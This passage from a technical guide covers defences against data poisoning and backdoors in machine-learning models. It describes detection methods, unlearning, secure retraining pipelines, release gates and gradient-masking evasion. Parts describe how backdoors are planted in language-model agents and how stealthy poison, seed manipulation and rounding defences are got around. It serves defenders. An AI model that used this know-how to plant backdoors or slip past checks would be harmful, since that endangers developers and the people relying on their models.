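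On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in one class were enough to create a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images with the trigger. After the removal step and retraining, the error rate on these images was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, as did looking for representations of unusual length.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least 6σ²/p, where p is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. With σ = 1, the distance must be at least about 11 for 5% poison and 24.5 for 1%. The constant 6 is conservative, but a small amount of poison is harder to find because the required distance grows as p shrinks.

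The method also removes many clean images. With 5,000 images in each of ten classes and 250 poisoned images expected, it removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. These are likely to include the most unusual clean images. One peer reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* objected that the team hadn't tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm.

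### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method also trains a network on the untrusted data and examines its last hidden layer. It compresses each image's activations to a few numbers and divides the images in each class into two clusters. A normal stop sign and a speed-limit sign activate different neurons, so stop signs that bear a yellow note and have been mislabelled "speed limit" tend to form their own cluster. In the team's experiments, the clustering separated poisoned images from clean ones more than 99% of the time.

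The algorithm always produces two clusters, even for clean data, so the developer has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues give three ways:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half. If an attacker can poison at most 10% of a class, a cluster with less than 10% of its images is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. The team suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster is suspicious.
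- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new model without the cluster and then classifies the removed images. If the new model calls 430 of them "stop" and only 40 "speed limit", their original label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The developer can also look at the images in a suspicious cluster. In the traffic-sign test, a mosaic of these images clearly showed stop signs with notes on them. The method needs no trusted dataset and is available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

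Neither method did as well in a later comparison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested several defences against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. This table gives the accuracy on images with the trigger (higher is better) for four of the attacks, two with wrongly labelled poison and two with correctly labelled poison.

| Attack and share of data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
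| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Correct labels, 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against mislabelled poison, the kind that Chen and colleagues designed it for. These figures suggest that the earlier results depend heavily on the details of the attack. They don't refute those results, because the networks and attacks differed from those in the original papers, and Khaddaj and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had a rival method. Their method was the most consistent, although inverse self-paced learning beat it on six of the eight attacks.

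### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this unreliability is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible picture and the labels were correct.

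Some triggers arise from clean data, without an attacker. In ImageNet, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make a model predict "tennis ball", and in CIFAR-10, antlers push a model towards "deer".

Now imagine two identical datasets with many cats in hats. An attacker made one, and the other comes from a website whose users like to dress up their cats. A detector that sees only the data must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. To do better, it needs an additional assumption about clean data or about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences and how each one can fail:

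| Defence | Assumption | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Poison and clean data separate inside the network | An adaptive attack keeps them mixed |
| Trigger reconstruction | The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Inverse self-paced learning | Poison doesn't help the model classify clean data | Subtle poison with correct labels does help |
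| Voting by models trained on separate data | Common features are enough to classify well | Accuracy also depends on features found in only a few examples |

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on examples with that feature, when the training set gains one more such example. If the output is 0.60 after training on 40 examples with a red square and 0.62 after training on 41, the strength at that point is 0.02. They make this assumption because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and a defence would then have no reason to pick out the trigger.

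To estimate these strengths, the team trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data for each experiment, then searched for the group of examples with the strongest shared effect. That is far too expensive for most developers. The assumption also failed in one experiment with 5% poison. Half of the dataset still contained more than 1,200 poisoned images, enough to teach the model the backdoor so thoroughly that adding another had no effect. The team solved this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%, but a developer who doesn't know how much poison there is wouldn't know what share to use.

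Malware detection has the same difficulty. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) used explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature affects a model's decisions, to choose a trigger made of ordinary file properties. They added the trigger to harmless programs, which antivirus engines would still label correctly. Classifiers trained on these programs then misclassified malware with the same properties as harmless. The defences the researchers tried could not reliably stop the attack, especially when the trigger blended in with legitimate software. Harmless programs vary so much that groups of them often share some properties.

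### Limiting the effect of poison during training

Some defences change how the model learns from the data instead of changing the data. A trimmed loss ignores the samples that the model fits worst. TRIM applies this idea to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. It trains on all the data, keeps the samples with the smallest errors, trains again on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

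The simplest regression model always predicts the average of its training data. Suppose the clean readings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5, and an attacker adds two readings of 30. The average rises to about 12.1. TRIM, set to keep five readings, drops both 30s and returns the average to 5. If the attacker adds two readings of 8 instead, the average rises only to about 5.9. But TRIM now drops the genuine readings 2 and 4 and keeps both poisoned ones, leaving 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, which average 7. The error is more than twice what it would have been without TRIM.

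Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack that exploits this weakness. It chooses poison that maximises

α · (error of the trained model) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection),

after scaling the two parts so that neither dominates. With α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. With α = 0.1, he cares mostly about staying hidden, and the poison lies close to the clean data. The team tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, against TRIM and two other robust methods, Huber regression and SEVER.

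For α = 0.1, most of the defences gave worse predictions than a model with no defence. Even against the blatant attack, some of them helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. Neural networks gave similar results. The attack wasn't tailored to any of the defences, so a fully adaptive attacker might do better. However, the attacker knew the training data and the model, and could corrupt a large share of the data. Corruption on that scale is more realistic for a fleet of identical sensors than for one spammer.

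The team's own defence, BayesClean, uses a model that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects samples based on where they fall within that uncertainty. Unlike most trimmed methods, it doesn't need to know in advance what share of the data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and the amount of poison is large.

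Differential privacy limits the influence of every sample, whether or not it looks suspicious. In the usual version, training shortens each sample's gradient if it exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. If the maximum length is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

Differentially private training limits how much added samples can change the probability of any training outcome. In the simplest form of the guarantee, with a privacy parameter of 0.1, one added sample can multiply that probability by at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, and ten can multiply it by at most e, or about 2.7. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing a certain fault, ten poisoned samples could raise it to at most 2.7%. For fifty samples the limit is a factor of about 148, which makes the guarantee worthless here. The noise added during training also lowers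 accuracy, and the limit on gradients reduces the influence of rare but genuine examples as well as poisoned ones. Developers of large networks usually choose privacy parameters much larger than 0.1, which protect against even fewer samples.

Adversarial training is a poor substitute for these methods when the attack is on the data. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tried it on detectors that learn continuously from network traffic. For each training sample, they added a copy altered by the attack they wanted to resist. With label flipping, this lowered one detector's accuracy on unpoisoned data from 93.6% to 11.2%, presumably because the added samples had wrong labels. With the same training, the detector scored 90.6% when the attacker had flipped every label. This apparent success is probably an accident of the test, because the scores suggest a task with two classes,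 where flipping a wrong label again restores the right one.

### Inspecting a finished model

A developer who downloads a ready-made model usually can't examine its training data. *Neural Cleanse* instead tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, using a set of correctly labelled clean images. For each class t, it looks for a mask m, which says which pixels to cover, and a pattern Δ to put there, that minimise

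the average of L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · (size of m).

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model answer t on every image x. The second keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose that, for each of nine classes, the pattern must cover about 100 pixels to make the model assign every image to that class, but for the tenth class it needs only 12. The tenth class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the 12-pixel pattern approximates the trigger. The developer can then block inputs that contain the pattern, or add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and retrain the model on them so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

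This search can miss several kinds of trigger:

- A large trigger, such as a hat, doesn't stand out by its size.
- If the trigger varies from one input to the next, no single pattern works on all of them.
- A trigger that works only on stop signs doesn't turn every image into the target class, so the search may find nothing unusual.

The search can also raise a false alarm, because a small pattern may make even a clean ImageNet model classify many images as "tennis ball". A reconstructed trigger is therefore a reason to investigate, and finding none doesn't prove that the model is clean. *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, addresses the related problem of inspecting a model that the buyer can use only as a black box.

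Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, on the theory that some of them exist only to recognise the trigger. The developer keeps pruning until accuracy on a trusted dataset falls to a chosen limit, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the earlier mail filter with a backdoor, the fourth input, with its weight of −5, responds only to the spammer's made-up word. Clean messages never contain the word, so pruning this input removes the backdoor without changing how the filter classifies them.

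Fine-tuning alone would fail here. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the fourth input is 0 in every clean message, so its weight stays at −5 however long the training lasts. Neurons in a deep network serve more than one function, which makes fine-tuning more useful and pruning more damaging. Chen and colleagues object that pruning lowers accuracy and requires trusted data that many developers don't have. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also train it so that the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

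### Looking for backdoors in language models

All these checks are harder to run on a language model. Trigger reconstruction for a classifier tries each class in turn, but a language model can produce any text, so the tester first has to guess what the harmful output would be. The trigger could also be almost any string of tokens, and there are too many to try them all. Activation clustering needs labelled classes, and Chen and colleagues' only test on text used a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

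Ordinary tests do little to detect a backdoor, because a poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. Those agents often kept the backdoor after further training on clean data, so a developer can't assume that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant will remove it.

It is easier to test for a particular danger. The owner of a command-line agent can put company names, common file paths and rare strings into its inputs and check whether it ever downloads a script from an unknown address. Each test should run many times, because a poisoned agent may run the command in only a few attempts. These tests would catch a trigger such as a company's own name more easily than a secret string of rare characters. If the developer discovers the trigger or the malicious address, a plain text search of the training data may find many of the documents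 that planted the backdoor.

### Tracing the samples behind an incident

After an attack, the developer has something that earlier defences lacked, namely an input that produced the wrong answer. Poison forensics works back from this input to the training samples responsible. Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, do this by elimination:

1. Divide the training samples into groups that have similar effects on the model.
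2. Approximately remove one group's influence from the model.
3. Check whether the wrong answer has become less likely. If it hasn't, the group is innocent.
4. Divide the remaining samples again, and continue until no more groups can be cleared.

If each round clears half of the samples, ten rounds reduce 50,000 suspects to about 50. Another method uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a particular sample were removed from the training data, without retraining the model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poison and tests them on attacks that change labels and on one that leaves labels correct.

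Tracing is possible only if the developer has kept the exact training data and a record of the input that caused the failure. It also finds only the poison behind that incident. If the attacker planted two backdoors and has used only one, the samples for the other may appear harmless throughout the trace.

### Full retraining or unlearning

Once the developer has found the poisoned data, the safest repair is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining can be very expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted samples. Many methods do this only approximately and without proof that it has worked.

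Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They also poisoned data for GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. This was a generous test, because developers rarely have a complete list.

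One of the attacks tried to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. These are the results for some of the methods, averaged over eight runs:

| Repair | Accuracy, 1.5% poison | Accuracy, 2.5% poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.90% | 43.26% |
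| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient ascent reverses the training steps for the poisoned samples, and here it reduced the model's accuracy to chance. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on clean samples and to differ from them on the deleted ones. The two methods that changed only the last layers left the model worse than it was before they were applied.

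Simply continuing to train on clean data undid most of the damage, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy with 2.5% poison. SCRUB recovered about 74%, so Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures seem to contradict their statement that it "completely fails" against this kind of attack.

The results for hidden attacks were worse. Continued training on clean data typically failed to remove a targeted attack, in which the poison makes the model misclassify one chosen image, even though overall accuracy was good. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. No method matched full retraining in both accuracy and poison removal across all attacks.

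The team also designed a test for traces that don't affect accuracy. They added random noise to 750 training images and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they measured how closely the model's gradient on each original image aligned with the noise that had been added to it. For a model trained without the noise, the average alignment would be zero. In one example, it was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods appeared to have worked when judged by a standard privacy test, which looks for unusually low loss on deleted samples.

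Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned samples seem to move the model's parameters much further than the same number of clean samples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean data doesn't affect, like the weight of −5 in the mail filter. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear and logistic regression, so they remain hypotheses for deep networks.

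Other work broadly agrees. *MUBox* (2025) found that success against flipped labels and backdoors varied with the type of attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, but it still treats removing poison as a test that existing methods often fail.

Full retraining can restore the backdoor if the developer has found only some of the poisoned samples, because the rest go back into the new model's training data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method designed for this case. It removes the backdoor by weakening the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, and it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. When tracing has probably missed some samples, it may be worth trying both retraining and a method like this, then testing each resulting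 model with the trigger.

For most incidents, the developer should restore an earlier trusted version at once, then retrain without the poisoned data. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary repair when no trusted version exists, or when retraining would take months.

Attackers can also exploit deletion. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poison together with other samples that cancel its effect, then asks the developer to delete the second group. In the spam-filter example, the attacker adds the message that scores 10 along with four that score 0, all labelled "legitimate". The average legitimate score stays at 2 and the threshold at 5, so Reject on Negative Impact would detect no harm from the five messages as a batch. When the developer deletes the four on request, the threshold rises to 5.4. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld,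 studies attacks on unlearning methods that do come with a guarantee, using samples designed to force a full retraining when they are deleted. A developer who accepts deletion requests from the public therefore needs to test the model after removing data as well as after adding it.

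## Controls on the retraining process

Filters and unlearning methods miss some poisoned data, so a developer also has to control who can change the data, code and model during an update. For example, a company might retrain its classifier for malicious Android apps every three months. Attackers keep writing new malware, and they can also submit files that the company may train on.

### Deciding whether to retrain

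The company has to retrain the classifier regularly because new malware keeps appearing. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. But when the detection rate falls, the cause may be natural drift or an attack, and retraining on an attacker's data would make the problem worse.

In a May 2025 information sheet on AI data security, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK suggest as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

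Someone applying this rule could mistake drift for an attack, or an attack for drift. One of the sheet's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would change the inputs overnight. A patient attacker can move a detector a little at each retraining, as in the earlier example of a detector whose centre shifts.

The company can catch some slow attacks by comparing each new model version with an older one as well as the previous one. Suppose an alarm goes off when detection of a fixed set of malware falls by more than five percentage points between versions. An attacker who lowers detection by two points a quarter never sets off the alarm, but a comparison with the version from a year earlier shows a fall of eight points. The fixed set also needs protection, because the comparison is invalid if somebody has poisoned the reference data, as the Australian Cyber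 Security Centre (2025) warns in separate guidance on AI supply chains.

An analyst should then look at the apps that caused the fall. If they come from many unrelated sources, drift is the more likely explanation. If most come from a few new accounts, the company should investigate before training on those apps.

### Letting new data in

The company collects apps from app stores, customers and a public scanning service. Each new app goes through five steps:

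1. The intake system records where the app came from and when, in a ledger that allows additions but no alterations.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file.
3. It holds the app in quarantine on an isolated machine and scans it.
4. Somebody other than the submitter decides the label.
5. The system limits how much of the training set can come from any one source.

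Before each training run, the company computes the hashes again, and any mismatch reveals a changed file. An attacker who can change both the file and its recorded hash would escape this check, so the joint data sheet recommends digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and a lasting change, such as cropping an image, gets a new entry in the ledger.

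Hashes also stop the expired-domain attack on image datasets. If the dataset's publisher lists a hash for each original picture, a user can discard any download that doesn't match. Hashes don't help with a malicious edit that gets into an official Wikipedia snapshot, because the snapshot's hash covers the edit too. Here the agencies recommend copying articles in random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them. A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with, so one suggestion is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

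The labels in Ghiani and colleagues' datasets come from the antivirus engines of the VirusTotal scanning service. In one dataset, an app counts as malicious if at least ten engines flag it and as harmless if none do, and the researchers discard apps flagged by one to nine engines. An attacker can still submit malware that no engine recognises yet, and it will enter the data as harmless. Rescanning after a few weeks should catch some of these apps.

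A limit on each source only works if the attacker can't easily create more sources. With 10,000 new apps and a limit of 1% per account, one account can supply at most 100. An attacker with 40 accounts can supply 4,000, which is 40% of the data.

### A firewall that learns from live traffic

*WAPP* (2026) measures how much such intake rules help. It describes a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. Most of these firewalls block known attack patterns, but this one learns what legitimate input looks like in each field and blocks everything else. A username field, for example, might accept only letters and digits. The firewall learns from live traffic, which can include attacks that the existing rules missed.

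The WAPP team first let the firewall learn from every request. After training on 990 legitimate requests to a login page and no malicious ones, the rule for the username field blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the traffic was malicious (about two requests), the rule let through about 17% of the attacks on average. It let through half at 0.5% (about five requests) and all of them at 1% (about ten). So few requests can weaken the rule this much because each one can add characters, such as an apostrophe, to the set it allows. In another application, the rule for a comment field let through three of ten attacks even without malicious requests in training, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

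The team then tested a filter with seven signals. It can:

- drop requests that the existing firewall has flagged, and ban a source after three flags;
- ignore requests that the website didn't answer successfully;
- require at least 50 network addresses before making a rule;
- require at least 50 requests;
- require activity over at least 12 hours;
- limit the number of requests it learns from each address;
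- allow a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field.

On a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, the firewall let through 23 of 66 test attacks without filtering and six with all seven signals. The share of rules that admitted at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. A resilience score combining these two rates rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests.

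The filter left 40 of the 116 poisoned requests in the data, but the rules learned from them were stricter, and the defense still worked. Removing the 90% requirement lowered the score to 77%, while removing any other single signal made no difference. The limit on requests per address didn't help at the amount of poison tested, but it might help against a single source that sends far more.

The team also simulated an attacker with 60 addresses who spread the poison over more than 12 hours, which satisfied the rules on sources and time. The attack still failed because the character the attacker wanted to add never appeared in more than half of the values.

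The filter's default settings are so strict that the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. It would reject "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few of the other comments contain a comma or an exclamation mark. On simpler fields, it blocked only 2.2% of legitimate requests.

For the username field, lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% let through all 43 legitimate names in a larger test, and the firewall still blocked all 13 attacks. But an attacker who can get a character into half of the values could probably pass a 10% threshold easily. The experiments used three test applications and simulated attackers, so the percentages may be quite different on a real website.

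### The training run

Once the data has passed intake, the company trains the new model on an isolated machine that can read the approved data but can't change it. Nobody should have permission to alter both the data and the training code, so that an attacker needs more than one stolen account to change both. In the joint data sheet, the agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate at the start of each run. If the check fails, the company should stop training and audit the whole database.

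The company pins its code by fixing the exact version of every library and checking its hash. Otherwise, an automatic update could bring in tampered code just before training. A ready-made model can also carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance recommends file formats that store only the parameters and can't run code. The company also logs the data hashes, code versions and settings so that another team can repeat the run and compare the results.

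An attacker may still be able to interfere with retraining through the random numbers it uses. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, explain that training uses random numbers to split the data, set the initial parameters and choose the order of the examples. A computer normally generates these numbers from a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the whole sequence.

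Prabhu and colleagues review earlier research showing that an attacker who controls the order of the training examples can lower a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. Every example is genuine, so every data hash still matches. In another attack, tampering with the noise in randomized smoothing makes a model seem certifiably robust when it isn't.

Prabhu and colleagues found several weak seeds in common software. Keras, a popular training library, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model across many users' devices, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the system clock. An attacker who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond.

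The tool RNGGuard finds the functions in a library that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. In one experiment, it raised the time for a single pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds, or to 132 seconds with statistical tests of the random numbers. The tool detected a planted change in how the model set its initial parameters. But statistical tests only check whether the numbers have the right distribution, so numbers generated from a seed the attacker knows can pass.

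Signing tools such as Sigstore and in-toto don't solve this problem either. They can show that nobody has altered a library since its release, but the developers may have released insecure random-number code.

The company needs to log the random seed so that it can repeat a training run, but an attacker who learns the seed in advance can predict the order of the data. A sensible compromise is to draw a new seed from the operating system when training starts and keep it in a restricted log. If training uses differential privacy, the seed must also stay secret afterwards, because anyone who has it can calculate the noise and subtract it.

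### The release gate

The new model should pass its tests on data that neither the intake system nor the training machine can write to. Otherwise an attacker who poisons the training data could poison the test data too. The tests should cover clean accuracy for each class, accuracy under newly computed attacks, and known backdoor triggers. The company should also compare the old and new models on each sample, because the average result can stay the same even if the new model fails against attacks that the old one resisted.

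Suppose the old model detects 850 of 1,000 known malicious apps and the new one detects 870. The new model may have gained 50 detections but lost 30, and attackers can now use those 30 apps again. Researchers call each lost detection a negative flip.

Ghiani and colleagues measured these losses by simulating updates every three months on two collections of Android apps. "Lost" in this table is the average share of malicious apps that the previous version detected and the new version missed. "Detected" is the share of all malicious apps that the new version detected.

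| Update method | ELSA, lost | ELSA, detected | TESSERACT, lost | TESSERACT, detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on new apps only | 3.17% | 84.00% | 2.92% | 84.89% |
| Same, with a penalty for changed answers | 1.05% | 83.68% | 1.75% | 81.30% |
| Train on new and all earlier apps | 1.16% | 87.08% | 0.54% | 92.28% |

With a simpler, linear model, the losses reached 6.44% under one update method. Even training on all the earlier apps didn't eliminate them.

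The penalty comes from a method called positive congruent training. For each training sample x, it adds a term proportional to

(α + β) · ½‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖²

if the old model classified x correctly, and uses α alone if it didn't. Here f_new(x) and f_old(x) are the two models' raw scores. If the old scores are (2, −1) and the new ones are (1, 0), half the squared distance is 1. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so this change adds 1.5 to the penalty if the old model was right and 1 if it was wrong.

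On ELSA, the penalty removed two thirds of the lost detections and barely affected overall detection. On TESSERACT, it also reduced the losses, but the new model detected 3.6 percentage points less malware in total. A gate based only on lost detections would favour the model that lets more malware through, so the company needs to check both lost detections and total detection. The penalty also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes, possibly including a backdoor, so the old model has to be a trusted version.

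Attackers can exploit these losses. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "Retrograde Malware Attack", in which the attacker waits until a detector trained only on new samples has forgotten an old type of malware, then brings it back. Antivirus products also keep signatures that catch exact copies of known files, but a slightly modified version can get past them. The gate should therefore include modified versions of old malware.

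Updating a model can make it vulnerable to attack on inputs where the old model was robust, even if overall robust accuracy improves. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,000 test images. Replacing one model with a more robust one made roughly 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable. In one case, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, as 144 images became resistant to the attack and 126 lost their resistance.

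One proposed training method penalises changes in the model's output on attacked images. It reduced the share of newly vulnerable images from 6.30% to 6.00% in one case and from 5.40% to 4.55% in another. In a few cases the share rose, so the retrained model still needs to be compared with the old one before release.

Angioni and colleagues also tried positive congruent training on these robust classifiers, using only unaltered images. In the worst case, clean accuracy rose from 87.11% to 94.65%, while robust accuracy fell from 59.35% to 15.95%. A gate that tested only clean accuracy would have approved this model.

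*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer-service records should therefore repeat the original model's safety tests, even if it trusts every record.

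### Signing, release and rollback

If the model passes, the company signs it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) provides a model-signing tool that hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Each device that receives the update checks the signature before loading the model, so it will reject a file altered in transit. The signing key should stay off the training machine. Otherwise an attacker who takes over that machine can sign a model that never passed the tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends keeping a registry of approved versions, so that the company has an exact record of what it has tested and released.

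Signing doesn't protect users from a model that was already poisoned when it passed the gate. The company can limit the damage by releasing each update in stages. It first runs the new model in shadow mode, where the model classifies real apps without blocking any, and analysts study where it disagrees with the old model. Then the company releases the update to 1% of users. If it scans ten million harmless apps a day and the update wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, a full release would cause 10,000 errors a day, while the 1% release would cause about 100.

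The shadow test needs realistic inputs. *WAPP* scores each firewall rule by how much evidence supports it. One username rule had a high score but was too strict for release, because it blocked 28 of 43 legitimate names when they were replayed through the firewall.

A staged release works well for finding errors that affect many users, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because an attacker can wait for the full release before using the trigger. The company therefore keeps monitoring inputs and outputs and keeps the old version ready.

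Returning to a known good state means restoring the data and configuration as well as the model. Suppose the company discovers in June that poisoned data entered its training set in February. The versions it released in March and June may both be poisoned, so it has to go back to the December version. If it restores only the model, the next retraining will learn from the poisoned data again. The ledger shows which entries to exclude. The December model will also miss some newer malware, so the company should add signatures for the most dangerous files while it retrains.

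### What the data controls cannot stop

The recommendations in the joint data sheet mostly protect data against unauthorised changes. They do much less against an attacker who supplies false or misleading data through the normal channels. This table lists the main controls and their limits:

| Control | What it can stop | What can get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted sources and a signed record of origin | Data from unknown sources, hidden changes to the record | False data from a source the company trusts |
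| Hashes and digital signatures | Changes made after signing | Data that was false before signing |
| Access limits, encryption and secure storage | Outsiders who try to read or change stored data | An insider with permission to change it |
| Anomaly detection and data sanitisation | Samples that look unusual | Poison that resembles clean data |
| Agreement between several sources or models | One bad source | An attacker who controls enough sources |
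| Certificates from data and model providers | Data that the provider knows is compromised | Poison that nobody has found |

The backdoor attack on malware classifiers from the previous section would pass nearly all of these checks. The ledger would record the true source of each poisoned program, its hash would match, and its label would be correct. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for web data, where human reviewers may approve a subtle edit that changes what a model learns.

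The agencies' advice to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples with clean data also looks weaker in light of the 250-document study, which appeared later in 2025. In that study, larger training sets gave little protection against a backdoor. Adding clean data may still help against other kinds of poisoning.

Recording where data came from is useful even when the data is false. If the company later traces a backdoor to one harmless-looking program, it can find everything else the same account submitted, remove those files and identify every model trained on them.

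## How to tell whether a robustness result can be trusted

Researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped every attack in their own tests but that other researchers later broke. The successful attacks were usually adaptive, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the testers used weak attacks.

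### How a defence can hide the slope

In the earlier example of gradient masking, very large logits left PGD with no gradient to follow. Some defences cause the same problem by flattening or scrambling the gradient, even though the adversarial examples still exist. The attack then fails, and the tester records the failure as robustness.

The earlier mail filter blocks a message when 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.5 is above zero, and the spam message (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.4. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest tenth before calculating the score. A tiny change to the message now leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing.

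An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets the old signs, (−, +, −). With ε = 0.06, he sends (0.34, 0.26, 0.04). The filter rounds this to (0.3, 0.3, 0), which scores −0.2, and lets it through. Without the rounding, the same message would have scored 0.04 and the filter would have blocked it. Rounding has made the filter slightly easier to evade, even though a standard gradient attack now finds no message that gets through.

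This is a simple case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's answer, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

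Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence randomly resizes each image, a gradient from one random version may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many versions. Other defences clean the input through a long series of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can often restrict the search to inputs that the cleaning would leave unchanged, which removes the need for a gradient through the cleaning step.

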